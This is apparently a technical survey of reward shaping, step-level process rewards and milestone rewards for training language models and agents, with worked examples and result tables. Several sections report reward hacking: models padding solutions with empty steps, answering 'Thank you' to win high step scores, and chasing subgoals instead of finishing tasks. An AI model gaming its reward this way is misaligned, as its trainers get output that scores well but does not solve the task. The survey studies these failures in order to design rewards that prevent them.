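In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) tested this on seven simulated robot tasks, such as opening a window or a microwave. A small vision-language model compared pairs of camera images and picked the one closer to the goal. A second model learned from these choices to rate single images, and its ratings became the potential. The researchers scaled the potential to stay below 0.9, less than the goal reward of 1, and set it to 0 at the end of an episode. Whenever they updated the ratings, they recalculated the shaping rewards for all stored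 experience.

The vision-language model's labels were correct only 48% to 75% of the time, depending on the task, and always picking the same image would have scored 49.5%. Shaping still sped up learning compared with the goal reward alone, though only slightly on the two tasks where the labels were no better than chance. When the experimenters added the ratings directly to the reward instead, the agent learned worse policies on three of the tasks.

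They also replaced the vision-language model with a labeller of fixed accuracy on the door-opening task. When every label was wrong, the agent started more slowly than it did without shaping but still learned the task. This is good evidence that errors in the potential do less damage than errors in the reward. However, agents without shaping sometimes reached the goal by chance on these tasks. On a task where that practically never happens, a potential that points the wrong way could keep the agent from ever finding the goal, even though the best policy hasn't changed.

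Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026), in *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, have a language model write a plan of subgoals and score the agent's progress on the current one from 0 to 1. They argue that these scores can be arbitrarily wrong without changing the best policy. Their formula, however, uses the old subgoal g in both terms:

$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s', g) - \Phi(s, g)$$

When the agent completes a subgoal, it receives γ times a score near 1. The plan then moves to the next subgoal, and the next reward subtracts the score for that subgoal, which may be near 0. The agent keeps the difference, as it would keep an ordinary subgoal bonus. The rewards would cancel only if the first term used the new subgoal and the potential included the subgoals already completed, as it did with the flags.

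Hounwanou and colleagues also checked the claim on a task with three states, and the same policy remained best under all four potentials they tried. But one of their figures shows potential left over at the end. A constant potential of 1 should lower the value of the start from 0.90 to −0.10, but they report 0.71. The difference of 0.81 is the end state's potential of 1 multiplied by γ². This leftover only rewards the agent for finishing in their small example, but it could reward the agent for quitting in a task with several ways to end.

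No potential can correct a mistake in the goal reward, because the proof shows only that the best policy under that reward stays the best. In the robot experiments by Tan and colleagues, the vision-language model's progress score also determined when the task was complete, and a score of at least 0.95 counted as completion. If a half-inserted plug scores that high, training rewards the robot for leaving it half-inserted. In a separate test, the model misjudged the outcome of 13 of 180 recorded attempts.

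### Comparing whole attempts

Shaping rewards that follow the rules do not change the advantages in group-relative training of language models. This training compares the total scores of attempts that start from the same prompt, and the shaping rewards add up to −Φ(s₀) in every attempt. Adding this same number to every score changes neither the differences from the mean nor the standard deviation, so the advantages are still all zero when every attempt fails.

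So a subgoal bonus that gives failed attempts different totals can't be a potential-based reward whose potential is 0 at the end state. Forbes and colleagues observe that potential-based methods require the total bonus not to depend on what the agent does. A designer who wants partial credit in whole-attempt scores has to give up these methods' guarantee that the best behaviour stays unchanged.

Suppose a programming task has three milestones worth 0.2 each and a goal reward of 1. One policy always reaches all three milestones but never finishes the task, so it averages 0.6. Another skips the milestones and finishes half the time, so it averages 0.5. Training on these scores favours the policy that never finishes.

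Making the milestones worth less helps only when some attempts succeed. If all eight attempts fail but two reach all three milestones, those two score 0.6 and the other six score 0. The two get an advantage of +1.73 and the others get −0.58, the same as if the two had solved the task. The formula divides by the standard deviation, so these advantages would be the same even if each milestone were worth 0.002.

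A subgoal reward without the guarantee can still leave the best policy unchanged. If every successful attempt scores exactly 1 and every failed attempt scores less, a policy that always succeeds is still the best. On hard tasks, though, the model may be far from any such policy, and the bonus then determines which imperfect policies training reinforces.

Giving credit to individual steps can change the result, depending on how the designer calculates that credit. Suppose two attempts start at a potential of 0 and reach the same state, with a potential of 0.3. The next step raises the potential to 0.6 in attempt A and leaves it at 0.3 in attempt B. Neither attempt progresses further, and both fail. With γ = 1, the step gets the following credit.

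| What the step gets credit for | Attempt A | Attempt B |
|---|---|---|
| Shaping rewards of the whole attempt | 0 | 0 |
| Shaping rewards from this step to the end | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| This step's shaping reward | +0.3 | 0 |
| The same plus the change in estimated value, with untrained estimates | +0.3 | 0 |
| The same, once the estimates reflect that both attempts fail | 0 | 0 |

Adding up the shaping rewards from the step to the end doesn't distinguish the two attempts, because the sum depends only on the state before the step. Using only the step's own shaping reward distinguishes them, but it permanently favours steps that raise the potential immediately. In the river puzzle with the passenger count, it would always discourage the essential fourth crossing, which has a shaping reward of −1.1.

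The last two rows show how shaping can guide an agent and still keep the guarantee. The agent also learns to estimate the value of each state, and a step gets credit for its reward plus the change in that estimate. Early in training, the estimates are uninformative and the potential guides the agent. As the estimates become accurate, they cancel out the potential, so each step gets credit for its real effect on the chance of success. But this requires a second model to estimate values, which group-relative training was meant to avoid.

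## Should each step of a language model's reasoning be rewarded?

Step rewards can help a language model learn reasoning faster, but in experiments so far they have worked best alongside a reward for correct final answers. When step scores made up most of the reward, models learned to write steps that scored well but did nothing to solve the problem.

### One problem, scored two ways

Suppose a model has to solve this problem. A bakery bakes 4 trays of 6 rolls, sells 15 rolls, and packs the rest in bags of 3, which it sells for £2 each. How much does it earn from the bags? An outcome reward is 1 if the final answer is £6 and 0 otherwise. A process reward scores each step, here 1 if the step is correct and 0 if it is not.

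| Solution | Steps | Outcome reward | Step rewards | Sum | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| correct | 4 × 6 = 24; 24 − 15 = 9; 9 ÷ 3 = 3; 3 × 2 = 6 | 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 1 |
| lucky | 4 × 6 = 24; 24 − 15 = 9; 9 − 3 = 6; so it earns £6 | 1 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 2 | 0 |
| late slip | 4 × 6 = 24; 24 − 15 = 9; 9 ÷ 3 = 3; 3 × 2 = 5 | 0 | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 3 | 0 |
| padded slip | 4 × 6 = 24; that makes 24 rolls; 24 − 15 = 9; that leaves 9 rolls; 9 ÷ 3 = 3; 3 × 2 = 5 | 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 | 5 | 0 |

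The correct solution and the lucky one get the same outcome reward, even though the lucky one subtracts where it should divide and then leaves out the price. The step rewards show where the errors are. But if the designer adds them up, the padded solution gets the highest total even though its answer is wrong.

These scores follow a labelling rule that *AutoPRM* (2024) describes. A person looks for the first significant error, meaning a step that is wrong or that rules out the correct answer unless the model revises it. Every step before the error counts as correct, and the error and every step after it count as incorrect.

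By this rule, a step can be correct without bringing the answer any closer. "That makes 24 rolls", for example, is true but leaves just as much work to do. Such a step is not a subgoal, since a subgoal is supposed to lead towards the goal. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, distinguish step labels that stand for whether the step is correct in itself from those that stand for how much it contributes to reaching the right answer. A designer can estimate the contribution by letting a model finish the solution many times from just before the step and many times from just after it. If the model succeeds in 4 attempts out of 10 before the step and 6 out of 10 after it, the step has raised the chance of success by 0.2. For "that makes 24 rolls", the change would be about zero.

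Human labels can make a similar distinction. *VersaPRM* (2025) gives a higher label to correct steps that show a sensible direction than to correct steps that are redundant. The higher label doesn't guarantee progress, because it also covers reasonable approaches that turn out to be dead ends.

### Early comparisons

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, compared feedback on final answers with feedback on each step, using school-level word problems. They measured how often the final answer was wrong and how often a solution with the right answer contained a wrong step. Feedback on final answers alone led to about the same rate of wrong answers as feedback on steps, and it required fewer labels. Getting the reasoning right as well required feedback on steps or a learned model that approximated it. Their best methods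 reduced final-answer errors from the previous best of 16.8% to 12.7%, and reasoning errors in solutions with correct answers from 14.0% to 3.4%.

They recommend outcome feedback when the designer can evaluate results reliably and completely, and process feedback otherwise. In teaching, for example, a pupil needs correct reasoning as well as a correct answer.

Lightman and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, used harder competition problems and collected about 800,000 human labels for individual steps, a dataset called PRM800K. They used the labels to train a process reward model, which predicts whether each step is correct. They then generated 1,860 solutions to each test problem and selected the one the model scored highest. The selected solution was right for 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% when they used an outcome reward model, which scores complete solutions,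 and 69.6% when they took the most common answer.

Lightman and colleagues used the step scores only to choose among finished solutions. They didn't train the model that wrote the solutions to earn higher scores. That kind of training is a much harder test of a process reward model.

### Choosing an answer and training a model

To choose among solutions, a designer has to combine each solution's step scores into one number. *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) multiplies the probabilities that each step is correct. Four steps with a probability of 0.95 each give a score of 0.81, and eight such steps give 0.66, so padding a solution with extra steps lowers its score. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues note in *Stop Summation* (2025) that earlier work usually used the lowest step score, which padding can't raise either.

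Cheng and colleagues trained a process reward model on PRM800K and tested it on another language model's answers, 1,024 per problem. On MATH, a set of competition problems, a single answer was right 42.4% of the time, the most common answer 57.4%, and the answer whose steps the reward model scored best 62.6%.

In this kind of test, the model that writes the solutions stays the same. If one solution in a million is nonsense that scores highly, a designer who generates a thousand will rarely see it. In training, if the model produces that solution even once, the algorithm makes it more likely. Consistent with this, Liu and colleagues find that process reward models are often better than outcome reward models for choosing solutions, but that their advantage in reinforcement learning is much less clear.

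### Earning reward by padding

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested step scores as a training reward in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*. They multiplied the reward for a correct answer by 5, then added the scores of all steps. Six steps that each scored 0.9 therefore added 5.4 to the total, more than the correct answer did.

The model learned to write many short steps, such as "Understand pattern" and "Find known numbers", which scored 0.98 and 0.97. Later steps were just a single word or an emoji. One of these, "Step nothing", still scored 0.13. Every score was positive, so adding a step never lowered the total. The return for that solution was 146.42.

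The way they labelled steps for the process reward model may be part of the explanation. A language model completed the solution eight times from each step, and the step counted as correct if at least one attempt reached the right answer. A step that left each attempt only a 10% chance of success would therefore count as correct 57% of the time. A useless step usually leaves the chance of success unchanged, so it gets a good label whenever the problem was already solvable. Yang and colleagues also report a study in which labels from repeated completions were often worse than human labels.

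Gao and colleagues proposed two repairs. The first, Clip, subtracts a threshold η from each step score s and cuts off anything above zero:

$$r_k = \min(s_k - \eta,\ 0)$$

With a threshold of 0.9, "Understand pattern" would earn 0 and "Step nothing" would earn −0.77. No extra step can increase the total, so the model no longer benefits from padding its reasoning.

The second repair, Delta, subtracts the score of the following step:

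$$r_k = s_k - s_{k+1}$$

The second-to-last step keeps its full score and the last step gets none, because the reward for the correct answer covers it. Adding up these rewards cancels every score except the first, so extra steps at the end no longer raise the total.

### Is Delta a difference in potential?

Delta resembles the potential-based rewards that leave the best policy unchanged, but it subtracts the next step's score instead of the previous step's. The table compares the two without discounting. It uses the step score as the potential, with s₀ as the potential of the prompt and 0 as the potential at the end.

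| | Difference in potential | Delta |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for step k | s_k − s_{k−1} | s_k − s_{k+1} |
| Sum from step k to the end | −s_{k−1} | s_k |
| Sum for the whole solution | −s₀ | s₁ |

If each reward is a difference in potential, the rewards from step k onwards add up to the same total whichever step the model chooses. With Delta, they add up to step k's own score, unless step k is the last, so the scores of later steps in effect don't count. This prevents the model from earning more by adding steps, but Delta loses the guarantee.

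Suppose one opening step scores 0.9 and leads to the right answer 50% of the time, while another scores 0.3 and leads to the right answer 60% of the time. With the weight of 5 on correct answers, the first is worth 0.9 + 2.5 = 3.4 and the second 0.3 + 3.0 = 3.3, so training favours the worse opening. The damage is limited because scores lie between 0 and 1, so training can favour the worse step only if its chance of success is less than 20 percentage points below the other's.

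The results on MATH for a small model, Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, show how much the repairs mattered.

| Reward in training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| none (before training) | 24.9% |
| correct answers only | 30.6% |
| plus step scores | 11.2% |
| plus step scores with Clip | 30.3% |
| plus step scores with Delta | 30.7% |
| plus step scores with both | 31.4% |

The 11.2% figure comes from the first of five rounds of training, because accuracy fell further after that. Clip and Delta prevented the collapse, but using both improved accuracy little over rewarding only correct answers. Across the six models that Gao and colleagues trained, the difference was between −0.4 and +0.9 percentage points. When the models sampled their answers at random instead of always choosing the most likely next token, the gain was 0.4 to 1.8 points.

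### Rewarding the worst step

Cheng and colleagues trace the problem to adding up the scores. A sum can grow with every extra step, and a high score early on can compensate for an error later. Their method, PURE, replaces the sum with the minimum. If step w has the lowest score, the return from step t is

$$G_t = \begin{cases} \min(r_t, \dots, r_n) & \text{if } t \le w \\ 0 & \text{if } t > w \end{cases}$$

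Suppose a four-step solution goes wrong only at the last step, and that correct steps score 1 and the wrong one scores −1. If each step's return is the sum of the scores from that step to the end, the returns are 2, 1, 0 and −1, so training would reinforce the first two steps of a failed solution. If the return is the minimum of those scores instead, all four returns are −1. Adding correct but useless steps can't raise the minimum.

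However, this rule penalizes three correct steps for an error in the fourth, just as an outcome reward does. Cheng and colleagues defend the rule by arguing that the earlier steps led the model to the bad one. Their process reward model still provides information that an outcome reward doesn't, because it can score a solution without being given the right answer.

In their experiments, training with sums collapsed after 25 updates. In one wrong solution from training, the sum favoured the three steps that planned the solution and penalised the six that carried it out, so the model learned to plan without solving anything. With the minimum, training stayed stable for more than 200 updates. The next table shows average accuracy on five sets of maths problems.

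| Reward | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (before training) | 38.6% | 39.5% | 33.5% |
| correct answers only | 43.8% | 48.3% | 40.6% |
| step scores only, with the minimum | 45.6% | 49.3% | 40.3% |
| step scores, plus correct answers for a tenth of the problems | 47.6% | 53.3% | 43.3% |

The runs with step scores also needed only about 30% as many updates to reach the same accuracy on one of the test sets. But these figures come from the best version of each model saved during training, which matters because every run that used only step scores eventually failed. In one, after about 270 updates, the step scores kept rising while the share of correct answers fell sharply. The model had learned to reply "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or with nothing. The process reward model reads a solution from left to right, so its high score for such an opening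 could not take into account that no solution followed.

The 53.3% also depends heavily on AMC23, a set of 40 problems. Without it, the lead over rewarding correct answers alone falls from 5.0 points to 0.6. For the other two models, the lead stays above 3 points without AMC23, so the benefit of combining the rewards doesn't depend on AMC23 alone.

### Rewarding progress towards the answer

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, reject correctness as the thing to reward. They point out that a model may need to write trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps on the way to the answer. They propose rewarding each step for how much it changes the chance of success:

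$$A^\mu(s, a) = Q^\mu(s, a) - V^\mu(s)$$

V is the chance of reaching the right answer before step a, and Q is the chance after it. The symbol μ stands for a "prover", a policy that takes over at that point and tries to finish the solution. The model in training then gets credit for

$$Q^\pi(s, a) + \alpha\, A^\mu(s, a)$$

where the first term is its own chance of success after the step, which the outcome reward already measures, and α sets the weight of progress.

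A simpler reward would be the prover's chance of success after each step. But that chance mostly reflects how promising the solution already was, so a step that lowers it from 0.60 to 0.55 would earn more than one that raises it from 0.20 to 0.40. When Setlur and colleagues tried this reward, the model began its solutions with "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM". The line earned a high reward because a strong prover can solve most problems after it, even though the prover could have solved them just as well without it. A reward for progress would give the line nothing. In theory, the two rewards are equivalent if the training algorithm compares all possible steps at each point, but in practice it compares only a few samples.

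Using a different prover matters because training on correct answers already credits steps according to the model's own progress. Adding the same quantity again would give the model no new information. A useful prover has to distinguish good steps from bad ones more clearly than the model itself does. One way to get such a prover is to give the model K attempts and count a success if any of them is correct:

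$$Q^\mu = 1 - (1 - Q^\pi)^K$$

Suppose the model compares two possible steps. The table shows the gap in the chance of success between them, in percentage points.

| Model's chance after each step | 1 attempt | Best of 4 | Best of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% and 15% | 10 | 29 | 19 |
| 50% and 70% | 20 | 5 | 0 |

On a hard problem, a few extra attempts make it easier to see which step is better. On an easier one, extra attempts succeed after either step, which makes the difference harder to see. This explains why the best prover was sometimes weaker than the model it helped. When Setlur and colleagues used progress to guide a search for solutions, a 9-billion-parameter prover helped a 27-billion-parameter model more than a 27-billion-parameter prover did.

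The prover's assessment of which steps are good also mustn't differ too much from the model's. The prover may be able to finish a geometric proof that the model can't, in which case it will reward the model for starting one. The method therefore doesn't guarantee that the best policy stays the same.

When the progress rewards are added up over a whole solution, the intermediate terms cancel, as they do with differences in potential. The sum is the outcome reward minus the prover's chance of success at the start. The progress rewards make a difference only because, as with Delta, each step gets credit for its own change in that chance and not for later changes. A good step in a failed solution can therefore still get positive credit.

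In reinforcement learning with models of 2 and 9 billion parameters, progress rewards raised accuracy on MATH by more than 7 percentage points over outcome rewards alone, and training needed about a sixth as many samples. The trained model also solved some problems that its predecessor had failed to solve in 256 attempts. Setlur and colleagues attribute gains of only 1 to 2% to earlier automatic process rewards. They don't yet have an automatic way to choose a good prover as the model improves, and errors in the learned estimates of progress limit the method.

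### Why DeepSeek-R1 went without step rewards

The Chinese company DeepSeek took the opposite approach with R1, a reasoning model it released in January 2025. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes how a first version, R1-Zero, earned reward only when it passed fixed rules: the answer had to match the correct one or the code had to run, and the response had to follow the required format. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), DeepSeek had given up on process reward models, which score each step, early in development because the team found it hard to define a single step in general reasoning and to judge whether a step was correct. The team also concluded that a learned step scorer "inevitably leads to reward hacking" and would need a retraining process.

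The experiments by Gao and Cheng support the concern about hacking, and defining a step is an equally practical problem. Setlur and colleagues, for example, treat each line as a step, so a model could create more steps by starting new lines. But DeepSeek describes a failed early attempt, which is weaker evidence than a controlled comparison. The studies that found benefits trained models of at most 9 billion parameters, far smaller than R1, so neither side has settled what happens at larger scales.

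Rewarding only the answer also had a drawback. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's own report, says that R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. The reward depended on the answer and the format, so it did not penalize either problem. DeepSeek later added a reward for keeping to one language, which made the model slightly less accurate but its reasoning easier to read.

Several works from 2026 defend rewarding only final answers, at least when a program can check them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) argues that correct answers provide enough signal in maths and programming, and that comparing a group of attempts shows which strategies work. But comparing attempts doesn't help when all of them are wrong, because the model then learns nothing from group-relative training. The guide also claims that R1 learned to correct itself partway through a solution, and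 that step rewards would have prevented this by controlling its reasoning too closely. That is plausible if the reward penalises every wrong step, but a progress reward would credit a step that repairs an earlier mistake.

Other researchers have kept step rewards but changed how they check the steps. *VeriGate* (2026) sees problems with using process reward models as the main reward, and proposes step-level supervision gated by a verifier. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) objects that a learned step scorer brings back the opportunities for hacking that checked answers had removed. It instead has the model build its solution from predefined operations with declared input and output types, so that a program can check every step. A program is harder to fool than a learned scorer, but a check on types alone would accept 9 − 3 = 6 in the bakery problem, where the arithmetic is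 correct but subtraction is the wrong operation.

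## Do milestone rewards help language-model agents finish long tasks?

In recent experiments, small language models completed more simulated household and web tasks when training rewarded them for reaching milestones as well as for finishing the task. When milestone rewards were weighted too heavily, or finishing earned no reward, the models sometimes completed fewer tasks than they did without milestone rewards.

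### Attempts that fail after a good start

Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents*, trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks such as finding an apple and heating it. The agent can use at most 30 commands per task. The researchers first used GRPO with a reward only for finishing the task. Fewer than 27% of the attempts sampled during training succeeded, while another 39% to 47% reached at least one milestone, such as picking up an object, but then failed. These partly successful attempts scored 0, the same as attempts that achieved nothing.

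If only one of the eight attempts sampled for a task succeeds, the other seven get a negative advantage, and training discourages everything they did, including the steps that went well. At the worst point, more than 40% of the actions that several attempts took in the same state were encouraged in one attempt and discouraged in another. These contradictions slow learning more than they misdirect it. They largely average out over many attempts, because an action that usually leads to success is encouraged more than it is discouraged.

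### Cutting an attempt into segments

The method that Wang and colleagues propose, BEACON, starts with a program that looks for milestones in the simulator's messages, such as a successful pick-up or a finished heating step. It cuts each attempt at these points, so that every segment but the last ends with a milestone. If milestone k comes at step t_k, an action at step t in the segment before it gets a reward of

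$$r_t = R\,\gamma^{\,t_k - t}$$

where R is the milestone reward and γ is 0.95. The action that reaches the milestone gets the full reward, and each earlier action gets 5% less than the one after it. Actions after the last milestone get nothing.

BEACON then compares attempts in two ways. The first is the usual group-relative comparison, based on whether the whole task succeeded. The second includes only attempts that reached the same milestone, and subtracts their average reward per action in that segment from each action's reward. The action's final credit is the sum of the two results.

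Suppose all eight attempts fail, but two pick up the apple, one on its third action and the other on its sixth. With R = 1, the average reward per action is 0.951 in the faster attempt and 0.883 in the slower one, so the amount to subtract is 0.917.

| Actions before the pick-up | Credit in the faster attempt | Credit in the slower attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | | −0.14 |
| 4 | | −0.10 |
| 3 | | −0.06 |
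| 2 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| 1 | +0.03 | +0.03 |
| 0 (the pick-up) | +0.08 | +0.08 |

The agent would learn nothing from these attempts under GRPO, whereas BEACON favours picking up the apple and the quicker way of getting to it. The slower attempt earned more reward in total, 5.30 against 2.85, but BEACON divides by the number of actions, so taking longer gives no advantage. The comparison leaves out the six attempts that never picked up the apple, so BEACON doesn't directly rank attempts that reached a milestone above those that didn't. It mostly rewards reaching the milestone quickly and the last few actions before it.

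### Results on ALFWorld

The table shows how often the trained models completed the task. GiGPO is an earlier method that compares actions taken in the same state and uses no milestones.

| Tasks | GRPO | GiGPO | BEACON |
|---|---|---|---|
| short | 76.7% | 90.7% | 96.8% |
| medium | 73.9% | 84.3% | 87.0% |
| long | 53.5% | 79.5% | 92.9% |
| all | 72.8% | 86.1% | 91.4% |

A long task is one whose shortest solution takes more than seven steps. Each method scored exactly the same on long tasks as on tasks with two objects, so the two groups are apparently the same. This may explain why BEACON did better on long tasks than on medium ones, since a task with two objects contains the same subgoal twice, which suits a method built around milestones.

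These figures come from a single training run per method and 128 test tasks of six types, or about 21 per type, so one task changes a type's score by about 5 points. The 39-point gap between BEACON and GRPO is too large to be explained by such a change. BEACON's lead over GiGPO is less certain, because GiGPO reached about 92% on two-object tasks in later experiments that trained for twice as long and allowed 50 steps per attempt instead of 30. Some of BEACON's advantage may come from learning faster, since it reached an overall success rate of 60% after 50 updates, while GRPO needed 120.

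Wang and colleagues also removed parts of BEACON one at a time, on ALFWorld and on WebShop, a simulated online shop.

| Version | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| complete | 91.4% | 75.6% |
| half of the milestones missing | 82.8% | 68.3% |
| cut at random points | 74.2% | 57.6% |
| reward only for the action that reaches the milestone | 81.2% | 62.1% |
| same reward for every action in a segment | 71.8% | 64.1% |
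| no comparison within segments (GRPO) | 72.8% | 56.8% |
| no comparison of whole attempts | 23.4% | 67.9% |

Cutting at random points hardly helped, so the benefit depends on where the milestones are. The detector doesn't have to be perfect, since BEACON kept about half of its lead over GRPO on ALFWorld when the detector missed half of the milestones.

The fifth row also gives an idea of how much these figures vary by chance. If every action in a segment earns the same reward, subtracting the average leaves zero, and BEACON becomes GRPO under the published formulas. The two scores are almost the same on ALFWorld but differ by 7.3 points on WebShop. Either the program doesn't quite follow the formulas or chance can produce a difference that large, which is quite possible with 128 test tasks.

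In the last row, the model gets no credit for completing the task. On ALFWorld its success rate fell to 23.4%, well above the 4.1% before training but far below GRPO's. Wang and colleagues explain that the model can then learn actions that reach a milestone but make the task fail later. On WebShop, where the milestones are pages on the way to the right product, milestones alone worked better than GRPO.

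### Subgoals written by a language model

Websites usually don't signal when a visitor has reached a milestone. *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Gooding and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper by a different group, presents MiRA, a method that uses a language model to set milestones and detect when an agent reaches them. Gemini 2.5 Pro reads the task, looks at a screenshot of the first page and writes a list of subgoals, usually four. If the task is to find an invoice's total, for example, the subgoals are to go to the invoices, search for the right number, open the invoice and identify the total. The same model later checks, step by step, which subgoals an attempt has completed.

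Rewarding each completed subgoal would still give the agent only four rewards per task. MiRA spreads the reward out by giving every step of a successful attempt a progress label between 0 and 1, which rises evenly from one subgoal to the next. In the paper's example, an attempt takes nine steps and completes its three subgoals at steps 2, 4 and 6. The agent spends the last three steps scrolling, checking and ending the task. MiRA stretches the last stage to the end of the attempt so that the label keeps rising after step 6.

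| Step | Subgoals completed | Progress label | Reward for the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | |
| 1 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.73 | 0.02 |
| 6 | 3 | 0.80 | 0.02 |
| 7 | 3 | 0.87 | 0.02 |
| 8 | 3 | 0.93 | 0.02 |
| 9 | 3 | 1.00 | 0.02 |

A second model, the progress critic, learns to predict these labels from the task, the actions so far and the current page. During reinforcement learning, each step earns the task's own reward plus a share α of the rise in the critic's score P:

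$$r' = r + \alpha\,\big(P(s') - P(s)\big)$$

The last column of the table shows this extra reward for α = 0.3, the value used in MiRA, assuming the critic predicts the labels exactly. This reward adds up to 0.3, compared with 1 for completing the task.

### How much of the gain comes from milestones

Training with MiRA raised the success rate of Gemma 3, an open model with 12 billion parameters, from 6.4% to 43.0% on WebArena-Lite, a set of 165 tasks on simulated websites. Most of this gain came from parts of the training other than the milestone rewards.

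| Training | Success rate |
|---|---|
| none | 6.4% |
| imitation of successful examples | 30.9% |
| the same, then reinforcement learning without the progress critic | about 35% |
| the same, then reinforcement learning with the progress critic | 43.0% |

The model gained about 24 points from imitation, 4 from ordinary reinforcement learning and 8 from the milestone reward, or about 13 more of the 165 tasks. When each model had eight tries at every task and needed only one success, the version trained with milestones still led by 7.5 points, so the improvement did not come only from solving the same tasks more reliably.

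How much weight the milestone reward gets is critical. Wang and colleagues tried several values of α for MiRA.

| α | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 30.9% | 31.5% | 36.4% | 28.5% | 25.5% |

When α was 0.5 or higher, the agent did worse than with no milestone reward. The researchers attribute this to the agent pursuing subgoals at the expense of the task. They describe the tasks in this test as held-out validation tasks, but all five figures match a whole number of successes out of 165, the size of the test set. If they chose α = 0.3 on the same tasks they used for the final score, the 43.0% is probably somewhat too high.

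Subgoals can also help without any reward. In a separate experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro kept a list of subgoals and checked at each step which ones it had completed. Its success rate rose from 23.0% to 32.1% without further training. It got stuck in about 40% of all attempts instead of 48%, but stopped at the wrong place slightly more often.

### How good are machine-written subgoals?

The MiRA team tested the subgoals by checking whether completing all of them went together with completing the task. They found that 79% of the attempts that completed every subgoal also succeeded (a precision of 0.79), and that 60% of the successful attempts had completed every subgoal (a recall of 0.60).

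The 16 failures are the more harmful error for training. An agent can open the right invoice, find the line with the total, and then report the wrong number. If the progress critic gives this attempt a score near 1, the agent keeps a reward of almost 0.3 for a wrong answer. The critic is poorly suited to detecting such mistakes because its labels come only from successful attempts. It learns what pages look like in those attempts, but has no examples of similar pages that an agent reached by mistake.

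The 40 successes with a missing subgoal matter less. An agent that sees the invoice in a list and opens it without searching skips a subgoal and may get less progress reward. With four subgoals and α = 0.3, missing one lowers the reward by at most 0.075, while success adds 1. The agent may learn the shortcut more slowly, but a failed attempt won't earn more reward than a success that uses it.

The number of subgoals an agent completed predicted success better than whether it completed the whole list. If we pick one successful and one failed attempt at random, the successful one has completed more subgoals about 84% of the time, counting ties as half. This is a good result for a list that no human has edited, but it comes from attempts by an agent that had already trained on such lists. Gemini also both wrote the subgoals and judged whether the agent had completed them, so the result mixes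 errors in the list with errors in the judging. Low recall could mean that the list contains unnecessary steps or that Gemini overlooked some that the agent had completed.

Müller and Kudenko's simulated robots learned faster even with unreliable machine labels. But unlike MiRA's rewards, theirs followed the rules for differences in potential, which limit the damage a wrong label can do.

### Milestones found in the attempts themselves

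*MileGPO* (Qian, Wu and colleagues, 2026) samples eight attempts at a task and joins them into a map, where attempts that passed through the same state share a point. It then looks for states that successful attempts have in common. The method uses no hand-written detector or second language model.

A state's score as a milestone has three parts. The first is the success rate of attempts that pass through the state minus the success rate of all attempts. The second is the share of successful attempts that pass through it. The third, which counts for a quarter as much, is how well connected the state is on the map. Suppose 4 of the 8 attempts succeed. Five attempts pick up the mug, including all 4 successful ones, so picking up the mug gets 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 for the first part and 1 for the second. All 8 attempts walk through the hallway, so it gets 0 for the first part. It still gets 1 for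 the second, even though walking through it doesn't help predict whether an attempt will succeed.

The method therefore needs a second check, which on ALFWorld keeps a milestone only if at least one step leading into it made progress. It judges progress by whether the step shortened the distance to the goal and how often attempts that took the step succeeded. It also identifies traps, which are states that failed attempts visit repeatedly and successful attempts never visit. The method gives extra credit to steps towards a milestone and reduces the credit for steps towards a trap.

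The comparison is with GraphGPO, which uses the same map but gives credit only for being close to the goal.

| Method | ALFWorld, unfamiliar settings | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| GraphGPO, no milestones | 91.5% | 74.8% |
| milestones, all with equal weight | 89.7% | 73.8% |
| milestones weighted by their scores | 90.9% | 77.2% |
| the same, with the second check (MileGPO) | 94.6% | 78.6% |

Giving milestones equal weight worked slightly worse than using no milestones, so a state that successful attempts pass through isn't automatically worth rewarding. The full MileGPO method did better than GraphGPO on both sets of tasks. On WebShop, however, its lead is only over the version of GraphGPO that Qian and colleagues trained themselves. The GraphGPO paper reports 78.7%, the same as MileGPO's result.

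The method also needs successful attempts to learn from. If all eight attempts fail, the map has no goal and no milestones, only traps. BEACON can still give credit if someone has defined what counts as a milestone, and MiRA can if its critic has already learned from successes on other tasks. None of the three can reward partial progress if the agent makes none, as may usually happen on very hard tasks.

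### Small models in simulated worlds

The trained models in these experiments had between 1.5 and 12 billion parameters. BEACON's small model did much better on ALFWorld than GPT-4o, which scored 48.0%, but the small model had practised on the same kinds of task while GPT-4o got only instructions. The result shows that practice helps, but it doesn't show that milestone rewards can make up for a model's size. Comparing BEACON with GRPO is more informative because both methods started from the same model. With a larger, 7-billion-parameter model, the gap between the two methods on long tasks was still 25 points.

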